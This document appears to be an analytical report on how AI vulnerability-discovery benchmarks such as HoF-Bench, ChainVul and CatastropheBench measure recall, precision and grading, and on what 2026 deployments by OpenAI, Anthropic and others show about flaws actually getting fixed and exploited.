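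GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux cases in earlier runs with internet access, and the run records show that agents retrieved exact fixes and, in one case, the original program that triggered the bug. It solved 106 in the final offline runs, but Lee and colleagues had also tightened the grading, so the difference does not show how much internet access helped.

The two new V8 flaws are good evidence that models can find unknown flaws in heavily examined software. They don't give a discovery rate, because the models were looking for something else.

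### Current software as the test

*Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) describes a test from the security company ZeroPath that uses current versions of widely used software, including OpenSSH, nginx and Firefox. The model receives the source code but no internet access and no hint that a flaw exists. It succeeds only if it makes the software run code of its choosing. The harness confirms this with a secret value generated for each run, so nobody has to judge a written report. ZeroPath plants no flaws and treats any confirmed success as a live zero-day to be reported privately to the maintainers.

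The score is meant to stay at zero, but a zero is hard to interpret because the model may have missed a serious flaw or there may have been none to find. Valentine acknowledges that a zero applies only to the agents, software versions and time limit in the test. A model could also find many less serious flaws and still score zero.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges graded by difficulty that use real software without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the Elite challenges. These percentages are not discovery rates, because some challenges require finding a new flaw but others can be solved by exploiting a known one in a realistic setup.

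OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes an internal test in which models look for flaws in current open-source software and are scored on the severity of the flaws they find and the quality of their reports. The test needs no answer key to compare models. But a model could earn the same score for finding a program's only severe flaw as for finding one of fifty.

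## What an accuracy figure measures

Even without contamination, a figure such as "68% found" depends on how the examiner ran the test and what counted as finding a flaw. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reported that figure for GPT-5.6 luna, a small OpenAI model that found 65 of 95 known flaws. The researchers work for AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities, and they built the benchmark from public CVEs that AISLE's own system had discovered. The flaws are in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl.

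HoF-Bench is not a clean post-cutoff test, because its CVEs are public and Simecek and colleagues say they cannot exclude contamination. But they publish enough detail to show what the 68% depends on.

The test covered ten models, all small or inexpensive. Each model searched for every flaw four times with an AI-written briefing on the code and four times without one. A filtering stage then discarded weak reports, and a larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compared the rest with the answer key. So for 68% of the flaws, at least one of luna's four searches produced a report that GPT-5.6 terra accepted as describing the flaw. The files luna searched were taken from the answer key.

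It is also the best result of the ten. Across all the models, the average was 54% with the briefing and 52% without, and the lowest score was 38%. The highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck, but luna found 65 flaws both with and without the briefing, so luck probably did not add much. The 95% interval for luna's score is 58.5% to 76.9%.

### Being told where to look

For each flaw, the harness named between one and seven files for the model to examine, always including the main vulnerable file. The median combined length of these files was 911 lines. By Korda and Evron's count, OpenSSL alone has 15,232 functions. HoF-Bench therefore tests whether a model can recognise a flaw in a fairly short stretch of code. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether the model would have picked out those files from the whole project.

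An earlier AISLE test led to a public argument about such hints. In April 2026, Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Claude Mythos Preview. In the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, a critic objected that the models had seen only snippets of code and had received hints. Fort replied that these were "toy experiments", separate from AISLE's real discoveries. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a reader compared the task to "distinguishing a needle from a single straw". By that reader's count, the models flagged one vulnerable function in all 18 attempts, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18.

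An accuracy figure also depends on the instructions given to the model. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built two tests from flaws recorded at Airbnb. In one test, the model reviewed the code change that had introduced a flaw and was told that missing a theoretical problem was better than raising a false alarm. In the other, it audited the code from just before the fix, starting from a list of files, apparently those the fix changed.

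Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% of 40 flaws in the first test and 71% of 49 in the second, a larger rise than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 rose from 52% to 61%, so it led Sonnet in the first test and trailed it in the second, but neither gap was statistically significant. In the first test, Claude Opus 4.7 opened no files for 12 of the 40 code changes and reported no flaws in them, so its 18% score partly reflects these skipped checks.

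### One attempt or four

A model can find a flaw in one search and miss it in the next. HoF-Bench ran four searches for each combination of model, flaw and briefing condition. Among the combinations with at least one success, 62% also had at least one failure. On average, one search found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four, which matches the headline result only by coincidence.

Going from one search to four added roughly 12 to 20 flaws per model, so a single search by luna probably found between 45 and 53 of the 95, or about half. If luna had an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw in each search, four searches would find

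1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%

of them. They found only 68%, because luna found some flaws nearly every time and others almost never. A score from one search therefore cannot simply be scaled up to predict the score from several.

Pooling searches from different models raises the figure further. One search from each of the four leading models would find 68 flaws on average, compared with 65 for four searches by luna. The 80 searches for each flaw, from ten models with and without the briefing, found 85 flaws in total. The same records could therefore support a headline of "about half", "68%" (luna's four searches) or "89%" (all 80 searches).

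Two scores are comparable only if both systems had the same number of attempts and could submit a similar number of reports. Without a limit on reports, a program could raise its recall by reporting every suspicious line. HoF-Bench allowed at most five reports per search before filtering.

### What counts as a match

HoF-Bench counts a report as correct only if it identifies the same code path, cause, attacker-controlled condition and effect as the listed flaw. Other tests count any warning about the vulnerable code, or require only the right function or type of flaw.

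As in the wolfSSL test, a looser grading rule can credit a report that describes a different mistake in the right function. Requiring the report to name the right type of flaw may not prevent this. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an email program in which one function has two mistakes of the same type, but the answer key includes only one of them.

Sun and colleagues had experts check 400 reports from four models. Counting every report as a hit matched the experts' verdicts on 35% to 58% of the reports, depending on the model. A GPT-5.5 judge that compared the causes matched them on 66% to 78%. The judge's errors affected the scores more than the ranking, since the four models stayed in the same order when the experts' verdicts replaced the judge's.

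Requiring a model to explain the flaw correctly, as well as flag the function as vulnerable, can more than halve its score. In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) tested models on 100 vulnerable Python functions and their repaired versions. DeepSeek-V3.2, with an assistant model to explore the surrounding project, flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but its explanation matched the documented flaw in only 36 of those. Across all the models and set-ups they tested, 26% to 55% of correct "vulnerable" answers came with the wrong explanation.

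A strict rule helps only if the judge can apply it correctly. Nobody has checked HoF-Bench's judge against human verdicts, and the errors that readers found in N-Day-Bench show why such a check matters. The judge was not told which model had written each report, but it comes from the same company as luna and several of the other models. Simecek and colleagues cannot rule out that it favors those models' writing style.

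Checks of other judges have mostly been reassuring. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge agreed with two annotators on 48 of 50 findings, and both times it was wrong, it had rejected a true match. In Sun and Meng's check of 50 cases, the judge agreed with one expert 96% of the time and with the other 94%. The two experts agreed with each other 92% of the time. In a comparison by He and colleagues, a judge matched people on 556 of 600 verdicts about code-scanning rules. About half would have matched by chance, so they also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

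*ChainVul*'s lower figures show that a good result for one judge does not carry over to another judge, rule or set of reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose HoF-Bench's judge wrongly rejected 10% of the flaws that luna found and wrongly credited 5% of those it missed. The true count would then be about 71, not 65. With 5% wrong rejections and 20% wrong credits, it would be about 61. The difference between these two counts is larger than the gap between luna and the third-placed model, which found 58.

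### The mix of code in the test

HoF-Bench scores vary greatly with the programming language. These are the results of four searches with the briefing:

| Language | Flaws | Found by the median model | Found by the best model | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 81% | 100% | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 63% | 73% | 2 |
| C | 45 | 31% | 62% | 9 |

An overall score is an average of these rates, weighted by how many flaws of each kind the test includes. The median model's rates give about 53% on HoF-Bench's mix. On a test with 70% JavaScript, 20% PHP and 10% C flaws, the same rates would give 72%, although the model would be no better at finding them.

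The type of flaw doesn't explain the pattern. Among the 37 flaws in authorisation and authentication (checks on who may do what), an average of 8.1 of the ten models found each JavaScript flaw, 5.8 found each PHP flaw and 3.0 found each C flaw. Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence in the web applications is usually inside the named files, while a flaw in C may depend on many calls elsewhere in the program.

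The language may not be the cause either. The C projects include OpenSSL, curl and GnuTLS, large codebases that experts have reviewed for years. WeKan, a task-management application, is the only one of the eight projects written mainly in JavaScript, so the 81% probably describes one application and may not hold for other JavaScript code.

### Recall without false alarms

Every case in HoF-Bench contains a flaw, as in N-Day-Bench's April run, so the 68% measures recall but not false alarms. Precision, the share of reports that are correct, also depends on how common flaws are in the code being examined (the base rate).

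Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are flawed. A model with 80% recall reports eight of the ten. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 9,990 functions, it produces about 500 false reports. Only eight of roughly 508 reports are correct, a precision of about 1.6%. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)).

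On a test with ten flawed functions and ten sound ones, the same model would have a precision of about 94%. The difference comes only from the number of sound functions. For half of its reports on the large program to be correct, the model could raise a false alarm on only about one in 1,250 sound functions.

Real programs can have base rates of this order. Korda and Evron's system examined eight projects with 64,132 functions and ended with 190 candidate flaws, equal to 0.3% of the functions, although it surely missed some flaws and some candidates may be wrong. In Lu and Lagaisse's test, about 2% of the functions were vulnerable, so labelling every function safe would have been about 98% accurate. One older detector labelled 91% of the functions correctly, but only about 5% of its alarms were right.

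People use "false positive rate" both for the share of sound functions that a model flags and for the share of its reports that are wrong. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports a rate of about 30% at the security company Palo Alto Networks, without defining it. It seems far more likely that 30% of the reports were wrong, which would make the precision about 70%. If the models instead flagged 30% of sound functions, they would produce about 3,000 false alarms in the invented program.

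### Reports that match nothing on the list

With the briefing, the ten models in HoF-Bench produced 2,088 distinct reports after filtering and rediscovered a listed flaw 514 times, or about four reports for each success. Simecek and colleagues call the remaining reports unverified because nobody has checked them. Some may describe real flaws missing from the list. Others may describe a different flaw among the 95 listed, since each project contains several of them and the scoring compares a report only with the flaw assigned to that run. The precision of these reports could therefore be as low as about 25% or considerably higher.

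Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri likewise do not count unmatched findings as errors. In the nine audits they examined as misses for Sonnet 4.6, the model still reported an average of five problems. In one audit, the listed flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service, and the model reported missing permission checks in five related parts. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri describe findings like these as real vulnerabilities. The findings are plausible, but the paper does not say that anyone confirmed them.

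*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages...* (2026) found that about a quarter of its tool's reports matched no listed file, and attributed this to both gaps in the list and over-reporting. Determining how much each contributes requires checking the reports, as DeepBinary did by rerunning crashes.

Flaws missing from the answer key also distort recall. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says that AISLE searched the FreeBSD operating system after Anthropic had finished scanning it with Mythos. According to Fort, AISLE found three more vulnerabilities, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed. Fort has an interest in the comparison, but the confirmations came from outside AISLE. An answer key made only from Anthropic's findings would have omitted those three, so a model would have received no credit for finding them.

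### Testing the flawed and repaired versions together

Paired tests like Lu and Lagaisse's do measure false alarms, because the model must flag each vulnerable function and clear its repaired version. It can instead flag both, clear both, or get them the wrong way round. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, ran such a test on 68 models. These are four of their results on 1,000 pairs:

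| Model | Both right | Flagged both | Cleared both | Reversed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.672 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 in the table but got the fewest pairs right. It called both versions vulnerable in 82% of pairs, and its F1 is almost the same as the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every function. Across six sets of pairs and seven leading models, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs the model got right.

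Guessing can also produce correct pairs. A program that flags each function with probability *p*, without reading it, gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives guessing a net score of zero on average. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but also reversed more, so its net score was lower, at 9.5 points against 15.8. For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

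These results don't rule out that the models can find vulnerabilities, because most of the 68 models were small and each was given a single function, which is sometimes not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. Sun and Meng's pairs come with the whole project. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 19% of those pairs right when it was given only the function, and 42% when it could explore the project through its assistant. Its net score, which is recall minus the share of repaired functions it flags, rose from 7 points (39 − 32) to 35 (80 − 45). Recall alone would not show that the model still flagged 45% of the repaired functions.

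That 45% should not be used in the precision formula as the false-alarm rate for a whole program. Repaired functions closely resemble vulnerable ones, while much ordinary code looks harmless, so a model would probably flag a much smaller share of the ordinary code. Some alarms on repaired code may also be correct, but Sun and Meng count them all as errors, even when the model describes a different flaw. *ChainVul* avoids this by counting a report on repaired code as an error only if it describes the original flaw.

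### Only flaws that someone found

HoF-Bench's answer key contains only flaws that AISLE's AI system found, so it is narrower than most lists of published flaws and unlikely to include flaws which that system tends to miss. By July 2026, AISLE's public list had 287 CVEs in 78 projects. Simecek and colleagues kept 95 of these, from eight projects that each had at least five discoveries they could place in a single old version of the code. The ten models also searched with a harness modelled on an earlier AISLE design, which could make the flaws in the answer key easier for them to find than other flaws in the same code.

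A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. A program has 100 flaws of a kind that AI systems find easily and 100 of a kind that they usually miss. One AI system finds 60 of the easy flaws and five of the hard ones, and these 65 become the answer key. A second system that finds 70% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones would score about 65% on this key, but it finds only 40% of all 200 flaws.

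The way flaws are selected can also make a test harder. The flaws that AISLE found in OpenSSL and curl had survived years of human review and automated testing, which had presumably removed many easier ones. Anthropic's harness scored zero on the nine wolfSSL flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview, so an answer key made from AI discoveries will not always favour other AI systems.

Answer keys made by people have their own bias. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found far more authorisation flaws than other kinds in reports from Airbnb's engineers, hired testers and outside researchers, and they attribute this to how those groups search. They sampled authorisation flaws and other flaws separately, and acknowledge that the mix they chose was partly a matter of judgement.

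As AI systems find more of the flaws that receive CVEs, tests built from recent disclosures will contain more of the kinds of flaws those systems find. This is another reason scores from different years may not be comparable. Simecek and colleagues point readers to a daily census for checking how typical their 95 flaws are. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, keep the census, which covers CVEs credited to AI agents from many developers. Readers can use it to compare AISLE's discoveries with those of other AI systems, but not with the flaws that nobody has found.

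## From test scores to security in practice

A discovery test ends when a judge accepts the model's report, so its score doesn't measure what happens afterwards. Outside a test, someone still has to check the report, then write and release a fix, and users have to install it before an attacker reaches them. In 2026 companies ran models on enough real software to give some idea of how these later steps go.

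### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI security model searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let a user with limited access take full control of a machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that one run, which cost $1.2 million in API usage, validated 948 such flaws and generated a patch for each. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

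The run began with 2,308 suspected flaws, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The system reproduced 1,724 of them, about three quarters, on isolated machines. It then built 1,169 working attacks, which covered 948 distinct flaws after variants were grouped together. A working attack is much stronger evidence than a language model's opinion of a written report, and few benchmarks require one.

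In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had found 166 flaws of the same kind for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run found 5.7 times as many for 2.4 times the money, even though kernel developers had three more months to fix flaws. Extra spending probably does not explain the whole rise. The rest could come from the model, improvements to the system around it, or both.

OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian report about the run, adds that the search covered about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel's code. The other 93% probably contains more flaws, but multiplying 948 by 14 would not give a reliable estimate of the total, because the agents chose the code that looked most promising.

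The run and its analysis took ten days. Radar Digital reports that by the end, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. OpenAI describes the maintainers as moving quickly, and 61 fixes in ten days is fast, although some came from kernel developers working independently of OpenAI. At that point, 887 flaws, or 94%, still had no merged fix.

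OpenAI's researchers still review the generated patches before sending them on, with good reason. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recent and complex CVEs under varied instructions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or passed the tests without removing the cause of the vulnerability. Six hard cases cannot give a failure rate for OpenAI's 948 patches, but they suggest that the number of patches generated overstates the number of vulnerabilities repaired.

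### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. In November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 217 flaws listed there as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

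The other November figures below come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, public or not | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
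| Reported to maintainers, no fix recorded | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The 217 fixes cover 0.6% of the 37,966 candidates. That share understates how often maintainers fix reported flaws, because most of the candidates have not been reported to them. Excluding reports that Anthropic withdrew or marked as duplicates, about 4% of the flaws it had reported had a recorded fix.

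Even 4% is probably too low. About 2,770 of the 4,866 open reports were added to the ledger after the September count, so many of them may still have been within the usual 90 days. The ledger can also lag behind repairs. Garrity notes that Anthropic published it on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September, so the 15 fixes added since then may reflect record-keeping as much as repair. VulnCheck also attributes 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of recorded fixes. Maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix, so some repairs are probably missing from the ledger, though the 442 may include flaws that were never in it.

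Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of it is right and part relies on an interpretation the figures don't support. Cornelißen also notes that the ledger omits any vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix without publicity. Nobody outside those companies can count these fixes, which could account for most of the project's benefit or only a small part of it.

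Even so, the gap between finding vulnerabilities and fixing them is real. One cause, which Anthropic had described a month earlier, is that models produce candidate vulnerabilities faster than people can review them. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had produced over 29,000 candidates in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000. If each of the remaining 23,000 took an expert two hours to review (a hypothetical but reasonable figure), one person working full time would need about 25 years to clear the backlog.

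### What maintainers receive

Maintainers used to get mostly worthless reports from language models. Anthropic says they now get high-quality ones. To illustrate the earlier reports, it links to a July 2025 post about "slop" on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

curl's recent experience is mixed. Anthropic now offers OSS Scanner, a free service in which its models periodically search the code of projects that sign up. By November, 34 reports to curl were public, and VulnCheck found that curl had rejected 19 of them as vulnerabilities. 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, adds that curl confirmed six, all of low severity. The remaining nine fall into neither group. Of the 25 reports with one of these two verdicts, then, curl accepted 24%, while Anthropic claims a true-positive rate of 94.2% for its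 findings overall.

These two figures conflict less than they seem to. VulnCheck says that OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers, so curl's maintainers may have been doing the checking that Anthropic's reviewers do for other reports. Projects also tend to keep reports of serious flaws private until they have released a fix, so rejections would be overrepresented among public reports. A rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing. But curl's maintainers have the authority to decide what curl is supposed to allow, and a benchmark's judge does not. A report can therefore describe the code correctly and satisfy the judge but be wrong that there is a security problem.

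VulnCheck questions the 94.2% figure because it also depends on how duplicates are counted. A duplicate may well be a genuine flaw, so counting it as a true positive is defensible when measuring precision, but would be misleading when counting new flaws.

The number of CVEs per Linux kernel release stayed near 500 from version 6.9 to version 6.19 and then climbed to nearly 2,000, according to a graph by senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that TechSpot (2026) describes. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as saying they are "completely overwhelmed". Because the kernel team normally assigns a CVE only once a fix exists, the increase also means that developers are now fixing about four times as many recognised flaws per release.

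Kernel developers have responded with stricter rules for reporters (Rudra, 2026, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*). New reporters must send one report and wait until someone confirms that it is in good shape before sending more. If they do not answer a maintainer's question within seven days, the maintainers will most likely drop the report. Willy Tarreau, who wrote the changes, says it is clear from a fair number of reports that the sender never read the guidelines. Under these rules, a real flaw can go unfixed because the person running the model could not answer a question about it, and no discovery benchmark tests for that.

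Someone can check the findings before the maintainers see them, but this adds to the cost. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every issue by hand, remove duplicates and reassess how serious each one is. OpenAI says they do this because its models find and patch vulnerabilities well but also produce "a high volume of false positives". The $1.2 million for the kernel run was the API cost and does not include such review.

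### Serious flaws and minor ones

Most test scores give every flaw the same weight, and models are not very good at judging how much each flaw matters. Echo, a security vendor, ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same versions of three widely used open-source packages, with the same harness and validation process. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker could not reach, 121 potential issues remained.

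The models rated 55 of the 121 findings as high or critical. Automated testing confirmed 31 at high severity. One issue was in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not classify it as a vulnerability because the package's documentation describes the behaviour. Echo's own tests rated it low, so a maintainer who worked through the findings in the order GLM-5.3 suggested would have started with a flaw that was not urgent.

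Echo has not named the packages because it is still disclosing the flaws, so outsiders cannot check these results yet. Echo also has a commercial interest in its co-founder's conclusion that flaws have become easy to find but not to fix. Still, the numbers are consistent with what curl and Anthropic have reported.

The flaws in OpenAI's kernel run are more serious than most because each gives an attacker full control, but the attacker must already have some access to the machine. Whether the attacks work also depends on how the machine is set up. OpenNET reports that 21 of them gained higher privileges in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, a competition that Google runs. That is about 2% of the headline figure of 948, but close to the 26 that the competition's skilled entrants had demonstrated in all of 2026.

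Some flaws matter far more than these. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) described a flaw in the kernel's networking code with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anthropic said it had exploited the flaw to run commands with full privileges on some servers. Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, two of the most widely used versions of Linux, had no fix at the time, so their users had to wait for one whether or not the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw. In a recall figure, this flaw would count the same as one of curl's six.

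### Who else would have found the flaw

A dated test checks that a flaw is new to the model, but whether someone else already knows about the flaw matters more to the software's users. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that a third of the Linux kernel flaws OpenAI's model found were already under public discussion. Some of that discussion may have begun with OpenAI's own reports, so the figure does not show how many of the flaws others had found independently.

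According to Rudra, the kernel developers based their new rules on the assumption that several researchers tend to find the same AI-discovered bug within a day. Keeping such a bug secret would then only delay the fix while others work on an attack. Reporters must therefore treat any bug found with AI help as public from the start. They post the fix openly but tell only the maintainers how to trigger the flaw.

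Echo's comparison seems to show the opposite, with different models mostly finding different issues. Of its 121 issues, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three. DeepBinary's searches of Windows also overlapped little.

Both can be true, because the overlap depends on how many people are looking. Suppose that any one search has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. Three searches would almost never all find it. But if a hundred people search the same code, the chance that at least two of them find it is

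1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 96%.

The case for publishing fixes at once is strong for the Linux kernel, which is searched for vulnerabilities very often. It is weaker for a mid-sized library, which may be searched only a handful of times.

Echo attributes the small overlap to differences between models, and its researcher Yuval Saggie warns that a defender relying on one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another. The warning is sensible, but the cause of the small overlap is uncertain. In HoF-Bench, repeated searches by the same model often gave different results too, so part of the gap in Echo's results could be ordinary variation between runs. Running each model on the same code several times would show how much of the gap comes from each. This would be cheap for some of the models, since Mitchell puts the cost of the search at $22 for GLM-5.3 and $30 for GPT-5.6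 Sol, compared with $303 for Mythos.

Publishing the fix at the start also widens the gap between a flaw's first public trace and its CVE date, which makes CVE dates even less reliable for establishing that a flaw became public after a model's training data ended.

### Whether attackers use the flaws

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities, and so far the same appears true of those found with AI. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, 14 (1.3%) were confirmed as exploited, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in the period. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 2.2%. By November, VulnCheck had found that two of the 442 CVEs attributed to Anthropic had been exploited.

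The figures do not show that about 99% of these discoveries made no difference. Some flaws may have escaped attack because a model found them first and the maintainers fixed them. Others had been public for only a few weeks when VulnCheck counted, so attackers had had little time to exploit them. The count also includes only discoveries that someone credited to AI, and an attacker who finds a flaw with a model has no reason to disclose the model's role.

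VulnCheck's data on timing is also mixed. The median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which leaves users less time to install a fix. But the number of CVEs exploited within 31 days held steady at roughly 200, even as the total grew. The share of exploited flaws with evidence of attack on or before the publication date fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. Garrity takes this to mean that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

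Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. This is consistent with VulnCheck's 1.3%, because attackers could exploit the same share of flaws sooner. It also finds that AI is changing the types of vulnerabilities people discover. If so, a test built from last year's flaws becomes less representative of this year's, even for a model whose training data contains neither.

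Attackers have the same tools. Google has reported the first case in which it identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw. Although one case doesn't show how often this happens, it means that a higher discovery score can't be read as a gain for defenders alone, particularly when anyone can download the model, as with GLM-5.3.

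### Does a higher score predict more real finds?

No published study appears to compare models' scores on post-cutoff vulnerabilities with what the same models later found in real use, so the evidence for a link is indirect.

Anthropic comes closest to claiming a causal link between test scores and real-world results. It says that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, and that maintainers began to receive better reports as a result. Models did find large numbers of real vulnerabilities after scores rose, and the two are probably related. But CyberGym mainly asks a model to reproduce a flaw from a description, and its cases were public by 2025, before the training data of many current models ended. Over the same period, companies also built better harnesses, spent far more on searches and hired people to filter the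 reports, any of which could have improved what maintainers receive.

OpenAI's two kernel runs are better evidence that newer models find more vulnerabilities, since both searched the same software and counted only flaws with a working attack. OpenAI presents the results as showing that stronger models find more. However, the October model is unreleased and has no public score on a dated test, so the runs cannot show whether such a score would have predicted the increase from 166 to 948 flaws.

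DeepBinary reports how many known flaws each of its seven models rediscovered and how many flaws each found that were still unfixed months later. Both numbers come from the same searches, so a lucky search raises both. With only seven models, the correlation between the two would also have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level.

The indirect evidence is probably enough when the difference in scores is large, because a model that finds almost nothing in a well-built test is unlikely to find much in real software. It doesn't help when the difference is only a few points. Claude Opus 4.8 found five times as many wolfSSL flaws in one harness as in another. In Echo's comparison on three packages, Mythos had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol beat it on one package, and GLM-5.3 found issues that both other models missed.
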